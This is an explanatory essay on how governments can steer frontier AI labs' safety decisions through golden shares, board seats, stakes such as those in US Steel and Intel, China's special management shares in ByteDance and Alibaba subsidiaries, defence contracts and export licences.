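# How Governments Can Redirect the Priorities of Frontier AI Labs: Shareholdings, Board Seats, Party Cells, Defence Contracts and Export Licences

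## What a lab decides about safety, and how a government can reach it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level in the world. Examples include Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind and xAI. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot are leading Chinese developers. Governments pass laws that bind these companies, but they can also influence them without new laws. They can hold shares in a lab, place directors on its board, set the terms on which the military buys its models, or refuse a permit that its business depends on. Such a power or dependency is a lever if a government can use it to change a company's decision.

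Only a few companies develop frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives several reasons for policymakers to concentrate on them: new and dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear first at the frontier, the law can fairly easily keep track of a handful of firms, and other developers tend to copy the leaders. Having so few firms also makes it easy for a government to press them one at a time, without a general rule.

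### Safety decisions

A safety decision is a lab's decision, based on the harm a model could do, about whether to train, release, restrict, withdraw or pause it, or to forbid certain uses of it.

A lab's first safety decisions concern training. Anthropic planned to begin pretraining its next model, the long opening stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, in November 2026, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the start by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay. A lab can also pause work already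 under way. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even when its safety rules don't require one, according to the change log of those rules (Anthropic, 2026).

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives an example of a restriction. Anthropic judged its Mythos model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it kept the model from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. It later released Fable 5, a version for the public. Fable 5 is also an unusual example of withdrawal, which means taking back access that users already have. In mid-2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on the model, though Anthropic maintained that the problem was too limited to justify it.

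A lab forbids certain uses of its models mainly through its usage policy, which is part of its contract with customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers the rules against deceptive campaigns into one section, after the company found that propaganda offices, state-run media and private businesses had used Claude to operate fake accounts and sham news sites. Anthropic also did not want Claude used for domestic mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and these two limits matter more in what follows.

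Most frontier labs also publish a safety framework, which states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and when the lab would hold a model back. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes the usual design. The lab names "tripwire" capabilities, such as giving real help in making a novel biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has one of these capabilities, the lab is obliged to respond, which may mean reporting to an internal body or to government, tightening safeguards, or halting release or development. The tripwires are often vaguely defined. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, Anthropic had not yet said which capabilities would put a model in the fourth of its safety levels, although it expected to reach that level within two years.

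Frameworks are also easy to change. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and the company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including one complete rewrite. Some revisions added checks and others only tidied the wording. But a company that can rewrite its promises on its own can also rewrite them under government pressure, and an outsider comparing two versions will struggle to tell whether such pressure caused the changes.

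### Who decides inside the company

In an ordinary American corporation, the board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, who runs the company. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have an incentive to serve the stockholders' financial interest.

Executives usually make the decisions about particular models. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a stand-in then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release. Anthropic's position is less clear. According to Stokel-Walker, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, found no explicit requirement in the company's prospectus that executives defer to the board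 on such decisions.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. This legal form protects directors who turn down profit but, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes, gives the public no way to make them do so, because people harmed by a decision still cannot vote a director out.

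Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to try to fill that gap. Its five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three through a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who now choose their own successors.

The trustees choose most of the directors, who oversee the people who approve models. Since April 2026 the trustees can also request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve its choice of reviewers. It is debatable how secure the Trust's powers are. From the start, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change them without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing, concludes that the founders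 and employees together can overrule the Trust. Investors who bought shares in the November 2026 flotation can do very little either way. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that they split 49.9% of the vote among themselves, however many shares they hold.

These mechanisms settle disputes among founders, trustees, staff and investors. A government has no role in them by default, so it needs another way to influence a lab's decisions.

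### Four routes to a safety decision

A government can influence a lab's safety decisions by acquiring rights inside the company. The Trust's holding shows that a share can give its owner the power to elect most of the board without any claim on profits. Governments can use a similar device, the golden share, which is a small or token holding with special rights, such as a veto over named decisions or the power to appoint a director. The Chinese version, the special management share, is usually about 1% of an operating subsidiary. Chinese companies may also contain a Party cell, a Communist Party organisation inside the firm, which requires no shares. In the United States, President Trump showed interest in June 2026 in public stakes in the leading labs, and the government already owned part of the chipmaker Intel.

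As a purchaser, a government has the leverage of a large customer. It can ask for terms wider than the lab's usage policy allows and buy elsewhere if the lab refuses. It may also be able to shut the lab out of other defence work. Anthropic's two limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, led to a dispute of this sort in early 2026 with the Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025. A developer can reasonably argue that it knows its model's failings and should not have to supply it for uses it considers unsafe. A military customer can reasonably answer that the law already limits what it may do and that a private vendor should not also have a veto.

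Governments also control permission to sell and export. A company needs an export licence before a controlled item, such as an advanced chip or a model, may reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. Licences therefore govern where a lab's models may go and whether a lab abroad can get the chips it needs for training.

The remaining route is available only when a company wants to change its own structure and needs an official's consent. The official can then attach conditions, as California's attorney general did when OpenAI reorganised in 2025. Not every approval gives a government this leverage. Anthropic could not sell shares to the public until the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, declared its registration effective, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November. But that step concerns disclosure to investors, and the cover of the registration document,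 Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), carries the standard warning that the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares.

General regulation covers everyone who fits a rule's description, whereas a lever acts on one named company through something that company has or wants, often on terms the two sides negotiate in private. Ball sorts proposals for general regulation by target. Some would police harmful uses of AI, some would regulate any model above a technical threshold, and some, including the kind Ball prefers, would regulate frontier companies themselves. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025, was general regulation because it required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. Export control is also formally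 general regulation, but it becomes a lever when officials decide a particular company's licence.

Nationalisation is the opposite extreme, where the state owns or runs the lab and makes the safety decisions itself. With a lever, the company still decides, but the government has made one choice less attractive or ruled it out. Some cases fall between the two. Hastings-Woodhouse considers whether the US president could use the Defense Production Act to gather so much computing power into a government project that no private lab could train a frontier model. The 1950 law lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets it control the supply of essential materials. The government would not have seized any company, but the result would be much the same. Whether the courts or Congress would allow this is in dispute.

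The Cairo Review describes a scale of state control that runs from reporting duties, through conditional permission and integration with defence work, to outright seizure. It expects Washington to stop well short of seizure unless there is a crisis. In its view, Beijing has even less reason to seize its companies, because it can already steer them through Party channels, procurement, model registration and the allocation of computing power, and because a takeover might drive away the engineers it depends on. The journal also argues that Anthropic, by withholding Mythos, conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. The facts don't fully support that argument, because the premise justifies careful decisions about release but does not settle whether a company or a ministry should make them.

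### Lab independence

Lab independence is a lab's ability to make and keep its own safety decisions when a government wants different ones. Plans for safe AI development rely on it heavily, often implicitly. In a safety framework, a company promises to take certain actions if its tests show certain results. Anyone who relies on that promise assumes the company will still be free to keep it, even if a defence ministry wants the model sooner or wants it for the same capability that triggered the promise. A usage policy protects no one if the customer can have it removed, and a voluntary pause lasts only as long as nobody with power over the lab objects. Anthropic built its Trust to give people without a financial interest a say in extreme events, but this guards against pressure from investors, not from a state. Whether planners can safely assume that labs will withstand state pressure has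 to be judged from actual cases.

### Five questions for each case

The cases differ a good deal in law and in politics. Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Who holds the lever? It may be a ministry, a state investment fund, a Party committee or an attorney general. Sometimes nobody is quite sure. In the Fable 5 episode, the Cairo Review writes, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision between them.

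2. What is the legal basis? A statute, a contract, the rights attached to a share and a condition on an approval are all possible, and so is a request with no legal force behind it.

3. Which safety decision did the lever reach? The answer can be none. A government may own part of a company for years and care only about factories or jobs.

4. Did it make safeguards looser or stricter? The comparison is with what the lab would have done if left alone. An order that takes a model offline is stricter in this sense even if the danger turns out to be slight, and a contract that removes a usage limit is looser even if the customer never does the thing the limit forbade.

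5. Could the company refuse, or appeal? A right on paper may be worth little if using it would cost the company its largest customer or its supply of chips. The US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which labs give the government access to new models before release. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects it of them.

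## The US government as shareholder: US Steel, Intel and the proposed stake in OpenAI

Since January 2025 the US government has taken stakes in private companies at a pace it had previously reached only in wars and financial crises. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, count about 30 announced deals by July 2026, worth $26.7 billion, in industries including chips, rare earths and quantum computing. Their figures come from Jonathan Hillman's tracker at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

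The US government's holdings in the steelmaker US Steel and the chipmaker Intel give it very different amounts of power. Neither company trains frontier models, so neither holding has affected a decision about AI safety. But OpenAI has since suggested that the government take a stake in it, and the US Steel and Intel deals are the best available guide to what such a stake could let the government do.

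### The golden share as a legal device

The British government introduced golden shares in the 1980s to protect the state-owned companies it was selling off from hostile foreign takeovers. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) lists France, Italy, Germany and Brazil among the later users. Golden shares became rarer in Europe after the European Court of Justice ruled that several of them unjustifiably restricted the free movement of capital. Some survive, including Britain's in the defence company BAE Systems and France's in Thales. China's special management shares in technology companies are a more recent variant.

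A company can create a golden share without a special statute by issuing a single share of a new class of stock and writing the holder's rights into its charter. The charter binds the company, so management cannot lawfully act against those rights even if every other stockholder agrees.

European governments mostly kept golden shares in companies they used to own. US Steel had never belonged to the state, and the US government obtained its golden share as a condition of approving a foreign takeover. Cooley and colleagues at the law firm Weil believe this is the first time a US foreign investment review has produced a perpetual golden share.

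### US Steel: one share and a list of vetoes

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews such purchases for risks to national security, and the president can block them under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. President Biden blocked this one in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and on 13 June allowed the purchase, on condition that the companies accept a national security agreement on the government's terms. They signed it the same day, according to U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025).

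The companies could have refused by abandoning the merger, but that would have been expensive, since US Steel had said it needed a new owner's money to keep its existing American operations going. Signing did not settle the matter permanently, because Trump (2025), in *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, reserved the power to issue further orders about the company. Biden's order had contained the same standard clause, and Trump had relied on it to reopen the case.

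The national security agreement is confidential, but US Steel's new charter is public. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) reprints most of the veto clause, and two summaries fill in the rest: one by Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, and one by S&P Global (2025). Without the government's written consent, US Steel may not:

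- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate outside the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay its promised capital investment, which comes to about $11 billion by 2028;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except for temporary idling or events outside its control;
- move production or jobs abroad;
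- make material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel, with some exceptions;
- ignore the government's recommendations on trade cases;
- make a material purchase of a competing American business;
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of the market benchmark;
- amend the charter itself, outside a narrow exception.

The government paid nothing for these rights. It holds one share of "Class G" preferred stock, which it cannot sell and which pays no dividend and carries no other vote. The share also lets the government appoint and remove one director.

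Oddly, the charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump", or a person he designates, while Donald Trump is president. At any other time, the power to consent passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House maintained that the share belongs to whoever is president, Spotlight PA (2025) reports, but the charter's wording doesn't support that. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to work on CFIUS cases, told S&P Global that the difference may matter little because the agencies answer to the president anyway. It could matter to a company, though, because a named individual can decide alone, while a department has procedures and staff who stay from one administration to the next.

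### How the government has used it

In September 2025, less than three months after the deal closed, US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City and concentrate the work at plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It promised to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called the chief executive, Dave Burritt, to say that he would not allow the change and that Trump would use the golden share. US Steel reversed its decision within days.

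WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reports that the White House confirmed it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". US Steel neither confirmed nor denied this. It said only that it had found a way to keep supplying slabs to the plant, and it declined to discuss its conversations with the administration. The timing fits the White House's account.

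It is less clear that the charter forbade the plan. The clause exempts temporary idling, and US Steel insisted that it was fully complying with the agreement. A court might have had to decide whether halting slab processing while paying everyone counts as idling a plant, but the phone call was enough to stop the plan. Strictly speaking, the president had nothing to invoke either, because an action that needs consent is void from the start without it. The government can therefore stop a closure by not signing.

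The golden share has also had effects beyond its written terms. In the summer of 2026, US Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs were negotiating new contracts with the United Steelworkers union. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) found labour lawyers divided over who gained. The union started the talks with job protections it would normally have had to bargain for, and it could press Cleveland-Cliffs, which has no golden share, to match them. But US Steel now has less freedom to change its investment plans if the market turns, which gives it a reason to be careful about wages. The government also has no veto over moving work to non-union plants inside the United States, which was the union's main worry about the takeover.

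### Intel: a tenth of the company and almost no say

Before the US government took a stake in Intel, the Commerce Department had promised the company grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, and further payments under Secure Enclave, a programme for making secure chips for the military. On 22 August 2025 the department agreed to pay out the remaining $8.87 billion in exchange for Intel stock. On 27 August Intel signed the amendment that put the deal into effect (Intel, 2025).

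The government gets up to 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), about 274.6 million of these shares correspond to $5.7 billion of CHIPS Act grants, at $20.74 a share. The other 158.7 million, at $20.00 a share, are held in escrow until Intel receives the Secure Enclave payments.

This made the government Intel's largest shareholder but gave it little power over the company. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no other governance or information rights. The department must vote for the board's nominees and any proposal the board recommends, and against any proposal it doesn't. It may vote freely if the vote concerns a breach of the agreement by Intel, would end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, or would make it much harder for Intel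 to meet its obligations under the deal. It also need not cast a vote that would break the law. On ordinary questions, a tenth of the votes therefore goes to management, and Intel warned its other stockholders that this would dilute their influence over who sits on the board.

The deal also reduced Intel's obligations. As far as the law allows, the department treated the company's duties under the original CHIPS Act grant agreement as discharged. It also dropped its rights to claw back the $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid or to share in profits from them. A grant agreement can give the government strong influence over a company, since it can withhold the next payment. The department gave up much of that influence in exchange for stock that it has promised not to vote independently.

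One part of the deal affects a specific corporate decision, which is whether Intel keeps control of its foundry business, the part that manufactures chips for other companies. The government holds five-year warrants that let it buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in that business falls below 51%. If the market price were $100, using the warrants would make the government about $19 billion at the expense of Intel's other stockholders. This penalizes a sale of the foundries but doesn't prevent one.

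### Why one share can outweigh a tenth of the votes

A stockholder with 10% of the votes can change a result only if the other 90% are nearly evenly split, and stockholders don't vote on decisions such as whether to idle a plant or release a model. A veto over a named decision lets its holder block that decision whenever it comes up, without anyone else's support.

The French government's 2015 fight with the carmaker Renault shows how hard it is to block a company's decision with ordinary stock. France used ordinary shares, although R Street, a think tank that opposes government stakes in AI companies, describes the case as one of a golden share. Renault's board wanted to keep a rule of one vote per share. To defeat the proposal, France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and it also needed a new law that gave long-term shareholders double votes.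 These measures let France block one resolution, whereas the US government blocked the Granite City plan with a telephone call and a golden share it had received for free.

A veto can only stop things. The US Steel share is powerful because the government mostly wanted the company to keep the same plants in the same places. A veto would be a poor way to make a lab train a particular model or build a weapon. Its effect on safeguards would also depend on its wording. A clause requiring consent before a lab releases a model above some level of capability could only make safeguards stricter, while one requiring consent before a lab narrows its usage policy could only make them looser. The US Steel charter contains nothing like either clause, but a lawyer could easily draft both.

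To get such a share in a lab, the government would need something to trade. Cooley and colleagues warn that CFIUS can now use the precedent to "effectively nationalize" any US business with a conceivable connection to national or economic security. That overstates the committee's power, because it has no role until a foreign investor wants to buy in. But frontier labs do raise money abroad, so a CFIUS review isn't a remote possibility. Whether the committee could attach conditions would depend on the size of the investment and the rights that came with it.

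A government shareholder can also gain influence in ways the share agreement doesn't cover. Mallaby cites a New York Times account of Lutnick calling technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to urge them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. The Intel agreement doesn't provide for such calls. A company whose largest shareholder does it such favours will presumably also listen to that shareholder's requests, though no public evidence shows that Intel has changed a decision for this reason.

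### Three kinds of director

People often treat any official or former official on a company's board as the government's representative. The legal position varies a good deal.

The US government has the right to appoint a director at US Steel. On 20 November 2025, Trump used it to name David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and gave the government's veto powers to William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Both appointments last only while the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The company's summary of the deal calls Shapiro's seat an independent directorship, though that can hardly mean independent of the government. Shapiro has one vote on a board to which Nippon Steel may appoint up to eight members, so he can't win a vote alone, but he can see what comes before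 the board. The Intel deal gives the government no comparable access.

CFIUS has long required security directors, whom the company appoints and the government must find acceptable. They check that the company keeps a fixed set of promises, and have no general duty to pursue the government's wishes. US Steel has them too. Its national security agreement calls for a committee of three independent directors who check that the company is keeping the agreement, approve important decisions on trade measures, and report to both the board and the government. Nippon Steel's *U. S. Steel Announces Board of Directors* (2025) names three independent American directors, whom the companies appointed six weeks after the merger. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global that much of what the golden share does is close to what CFIUS often asks for,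 but that he had not seen a company issue stock to the government before.

Some companies choose former officials as directors themselves, as OpenAI did in June 2024 when it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency until earlier that year. The government had no right to fill that seat and has no power to remove him. He may bring the security services' outlook to the board, and he surely makes it easier for the company to talk to them. But he owes his legal duties to OpenAI, and his presence doesn't oblige anyone there to agree to what the government wants.

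### The proposal for AI companies

OpenAI proposed the idea itself. Its April 2026 policy paper called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give Americans a direct share in the growth AI brings. American Action Forum's *AI*, a critical briefing from a centre-right think tank, says OpenAI could reportedly donate equity to start the fund. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately raising the possibility of a government stake with administration officials before politicians took it up in public.

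Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a much larger plan on 2 June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, take seats on the companies' boards and pay dividends to citizens. Sanders wants to use the votes to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Three days later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that a partnership with them "would be a beautiful thing". His version was voluntary and its purpose was profit. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* quotes him as saying he was not that far from Sanders on the economics.

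In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake and that it hoped other labs would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying they were very preliminary.

At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion. That is nearly five times what the government put into Intel, but only about $125 per American. Mallaby considered a more generous version, in which the government takes 5% of the 12 largest American technology companies involved in AI, including Apple, and divides it among citizens under 18. Each would get a one-time sum of a little under $20,000.

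A 5% stake would give the government almost no control over OpenAI. It could tip a stockholder vote only if the other 95% were split by less than five points, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not the stockholders, chooses the board. At Anthropic, where the founders' single share outvotes all the others, a government with 5% of the remaining stock would have about 2.5% of the general vote and no say over the directors whom the Trust elects. Axios mentions no veto or board seat in OpenAI's offer. If OpenAI added a share like the one the government holds in US Steel, the 5% stake would add little to the government's control.

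Sanders's bill would put half of OpenAI's stock, worth $426 billion at the same valuation, into a public fund through a tax. In a company without special voting shares, half the votes are enough to block any proposal that needs a majority. The bill's board seats would also give public representatives a role in overseeing decisions about models. At a company with special voting shares, the fund's share of the vote would depend on whether the tax applied to those shares too. If it took only half of Anthropic's ordinary stock, the fund would have about a quarter of the general vote.

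Either plan probably needs Congress. The administration could take its Intel stake because Congress had already approved the CHIPS Act money, but AI labs have no such grants to convert into shares. The American Action Forum argues that even a gift of shares would require Congress to create a fund, name an agency to hold the stock, and set rules for selling it and spending the proceeds. A lawsuit challenges the Intel deal on the grounds that only Congress can authorise the government to become part-owner of a publicly traded company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a framework for such investments that might also cover the existing ones. In July 2026 Patterson expected Congress not to act on any of this for the rest of the year, because members would soon be campaigning for the midterm elections.

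### When the regulator owns stock

The obvious objection to any government stake in a company is that the government also regulates it. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. A 5% stake would have given the government a financial interest in that decision.

If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or about $85 billion, the government would lose $4.3 billion on its 5% stake, well under a thousandth of what it spends in a year. An official looking only at the budget would barely notice. Under Sanders's bill, the same decision would cost the public fund $43 billion. The bill would give the government votes it could use to insist on caution, but it would also make the government's potential loss from doing so ten times as large.

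Politicians also have a motive beyond the budget, because they like to point to a portfolio that has gone up. Trump has joked about the Intel stake that he should be a stockbroker, and Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, in a strong market for chip companies. A president who boasts about a holding would be reluctant to announce a safety order that sharply lowers its value.

The evidence for favouritism is stronger than the evidence for lenient regulation. Lutnick clearly used his position to help a company the government part-owns when he made calls on Intel's behalf. Mallaby suspects that Altman hopes for similar help. Mallaby thinks OpenAI's finances are weak, and that a government stake before a stock market flotation would lead investors to expect public contracts. Patterson disagrees because OpenAI seems to her to have plenty of access to capital.

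R Street's example of regulators going easy on a company the state partly owns is Deutsche Telekom. Germany part-privatised its telephone company in 1996 and kept a large stake. The company then lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, and German broadband fell behind that of other European countries. The story is plausible, but R Street doesn't show that the state's shares caused the lag, and former monopolies lobby for protection whoever owns them. Its account of Airbus, the European aircraft maker, is about political interference. When the A380 airliner ran more than two years late, the French president and the German chancellor bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs. Interference like this would endanger a lab's independence even if the government never softened a rule.

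Intel warned investors that the government's interests might differ from those of other stockholders, and that the government's stake and its power over laws and regulations affecting Intel might limit the deals the company could make. It also warned that other countries might subject it to extra rules, such as those on foreign subsidies, a serious risk for a company that makes 76% of its sales outside the United States. An AI lab that sells to foreign governments and businesses would have the same concern.

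Supporters of public stakes argue that they would spread some of the gains from AI. If AI makes capital more valuable and labour less so, the gains will go to people who already own shares, and the bottom half of Americans own only about 2.5% of the country's wealth. Hillman adds that when taxpayers carry the risk of supporting a company, they should share in its success, as they did when the government made a profit on warrants from the Chrysler bailout of 1980. That argument is weaker for OpenAI, which has not had a bailout. By Hillman's own tests, a good government investment goes to a strategically important field that private investors neglect, and they are plainly not neglecting AI.

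Some supporters of government stakes would address the conflict of interest by putting the shares in accounts for individual Americans or in a fund at arm's length from politicians. Hillman likes the idea of a fund but concedes that it may be unrealistic to expect real insulation from politics. Another reply is that the government already profits when labs do well, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake would add a smaller financial interest to one that is not usually thought to disqualify it from regulating them. This is a good answer to the general fear of lax regulation, but a weaker one to the fear of favouritism. The Treasury gains just as much from taxing a rival's profits, whereas the stake pays only if the chosen company does well.

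Altman proposes to avoid favouritism by having every lab give up a similar share, but the government would then own part of every competitor in the industry. The American Action Forum points out that the Clayton Act forbids one person to serve as a director of two competing companies, and that putting a different official on each board would evade the purpose of the law, since all of them would represent the same owner. It fears coordination and slower innovation. Someone who thinks the labs are racing too fast might welcome both, if they trusted the government as an owner. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until shortly before the June announcements, does not trust it, partly because of what a future Democratic administration would do with the shares.

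Trump's version lets each lab refuse, but refusing would disappoint the administration that was then deciding when OpenAI could release its best models.

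## China's 1% shares in ByteDance and Alibaba

The Chinese government holds special management shares, its version of the golden share, in subsidiaries of several of the country's largest internet companies. It pays for these shares, unlike the US government with its golden share in US Steel. So far it has used them mainly to control what people in China read and watch. But ByteDance and Alibaba also build Doubao and Qwen, two of China's leading families of AI models, so it matters whether the state's rights extend to decisions about models.

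### How the share works

Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a study of Chinese corporate records, traces the shares to a reform that Xi Jinping proposed in 2013. A government fund would take a small stake in a large media company or its subsidiary, so that the company could raise private and foreign money while the state kept some influence. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times investigation published in The Irish Times in January 2023. In May 2017 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, ordered all providers of internet news to adopt the system.

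Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, has published the clearest account of how one of these shares works. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet information services, so Weibo's parent, a Cayman Islands company listed in New York and Hong Kong, owns none of Beijing Weimeng Technology, which holds Weibo's Chinese licences. Four Chinese employees own 99% of Weimeng on paper, and contracts give the listed group their votes and nearly all the economic benefit.

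A company belonging to the regulator's China Internet Investment Fund bought the other 1% in April 2020 for RMB10.7 million. According to Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the purchase gave the company the right to appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and to veto certain content decisions and certain future financings. The four employees are bound by contracts that let Weibo vote their shares and, where the law allows, buy them out. The state's company never signed these contracts, so Weibo can do neither with the state's 1%.

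Weimeng and a sister company with the same structure bring in about 86% of Weibo's revenue, so a director there sees most of the business. Weimeng also needs a licence to republish news, and its current one expires in July 2028. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees internet news, is both Weimeng's regulator and the body behind its smallest shareholder.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

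Corporate records usually show who holds these shares and who the new director is, but not what the director can veto.

| Company | Subsidiary and date | State body behind the share | Director | Evidence about the rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng, April 2020 | Internet regulator's fund | One of three seats | Weibo's own annual report |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, April 2021 | Regulator's fund, the state broadcaster China Media Group and Beijing's city government | Wu Shugang | Company charter, which the Financial Times saw |
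| Kuaishou (short videos) | Beijing Kuaishou Technology, late 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Shi Yesen | Kuaishou denies that the station has a veto |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao, January 2023 | Regulator's fund | Zhou Mo | Unnamed sources, on the purpose only |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue, October 2023 | A company with ties to the regulator | None reported | None |

ByteDance's terms are the most detailed. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) identifies the three state bodies that hold the share through a joint company. KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* reports that this company paid RMB2 million, about $309,000 at the time. That is very little for 1% of the main Chinese unit of such a valuable group, so the state was presumably paying for the rights attached to the share.

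The joint company put Wu Shugang on the subsidiary's three-member board. Wu is a Communist Party official who had run the regulator's division for supervising online commentary. Under the charter, he has a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the use of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but his powers over content are stronger. The company needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor in chief, who is in effect the chief censor. He may also chair the content safety committee or choose its chair, and the board must meet whenever he proposes it.

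Much less is known about the Alibaba share. Business records show that the regulator's fund acquired 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao on 4 January 2023 and that a Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator, joined the board. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Youku, a video site, and UCWeb, a web browser. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* puts Alibaba's entertainment and culture arm at about 4% of the group's revenue, so this share is in a small part of Alibaba's business.

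Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, tried to influence the choice of its state shareholder. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it wanted an entity from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the regulator's Beijing fund. Tencent seems to have failed, because the buyer in October 2023 was a Beijing company whose officers also appear at the regulator's other holding companies. Kuaishou's state shareholder, however, was a local broadcaster. Companies could apparently bargain over who held the share, but none is known to have refused it.

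### Do the shares cover Doubao and Qwen?

A share in a subsidiary gives its holder rights over that subsidiary, but not automatically over the rest of the group. At a congressional hearing in March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Chinese Communist Party controlled TikTok. When Chew said no, Crenshaw pointed to the government's golden shares in TikTok's parent, ByteDance (The Wire China, 2023). But the state's share is in ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary. A person familiar with the matter said that it was not a stake in TikTok or in the Cayman Islands parent (Yang and Goh, 2021). In 2022 ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service, after the Chinese version of TikTok, to distance Wu from its global products.

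ByteDance told the South China Morning Post in 2021 that the subsidiary dealt with some of its Chinese video and information platforms and held some of their licences. It later specified Douyin and the news app Toutiao. Alibaba's share reportedly concerns a video site and a browser. Neither description mentions an AI model. But the detailed accounts of both shares date from January 2023 or earlier, before the public could use Doubao or Qwen, so they don't show whether the state's rights now cover those models.

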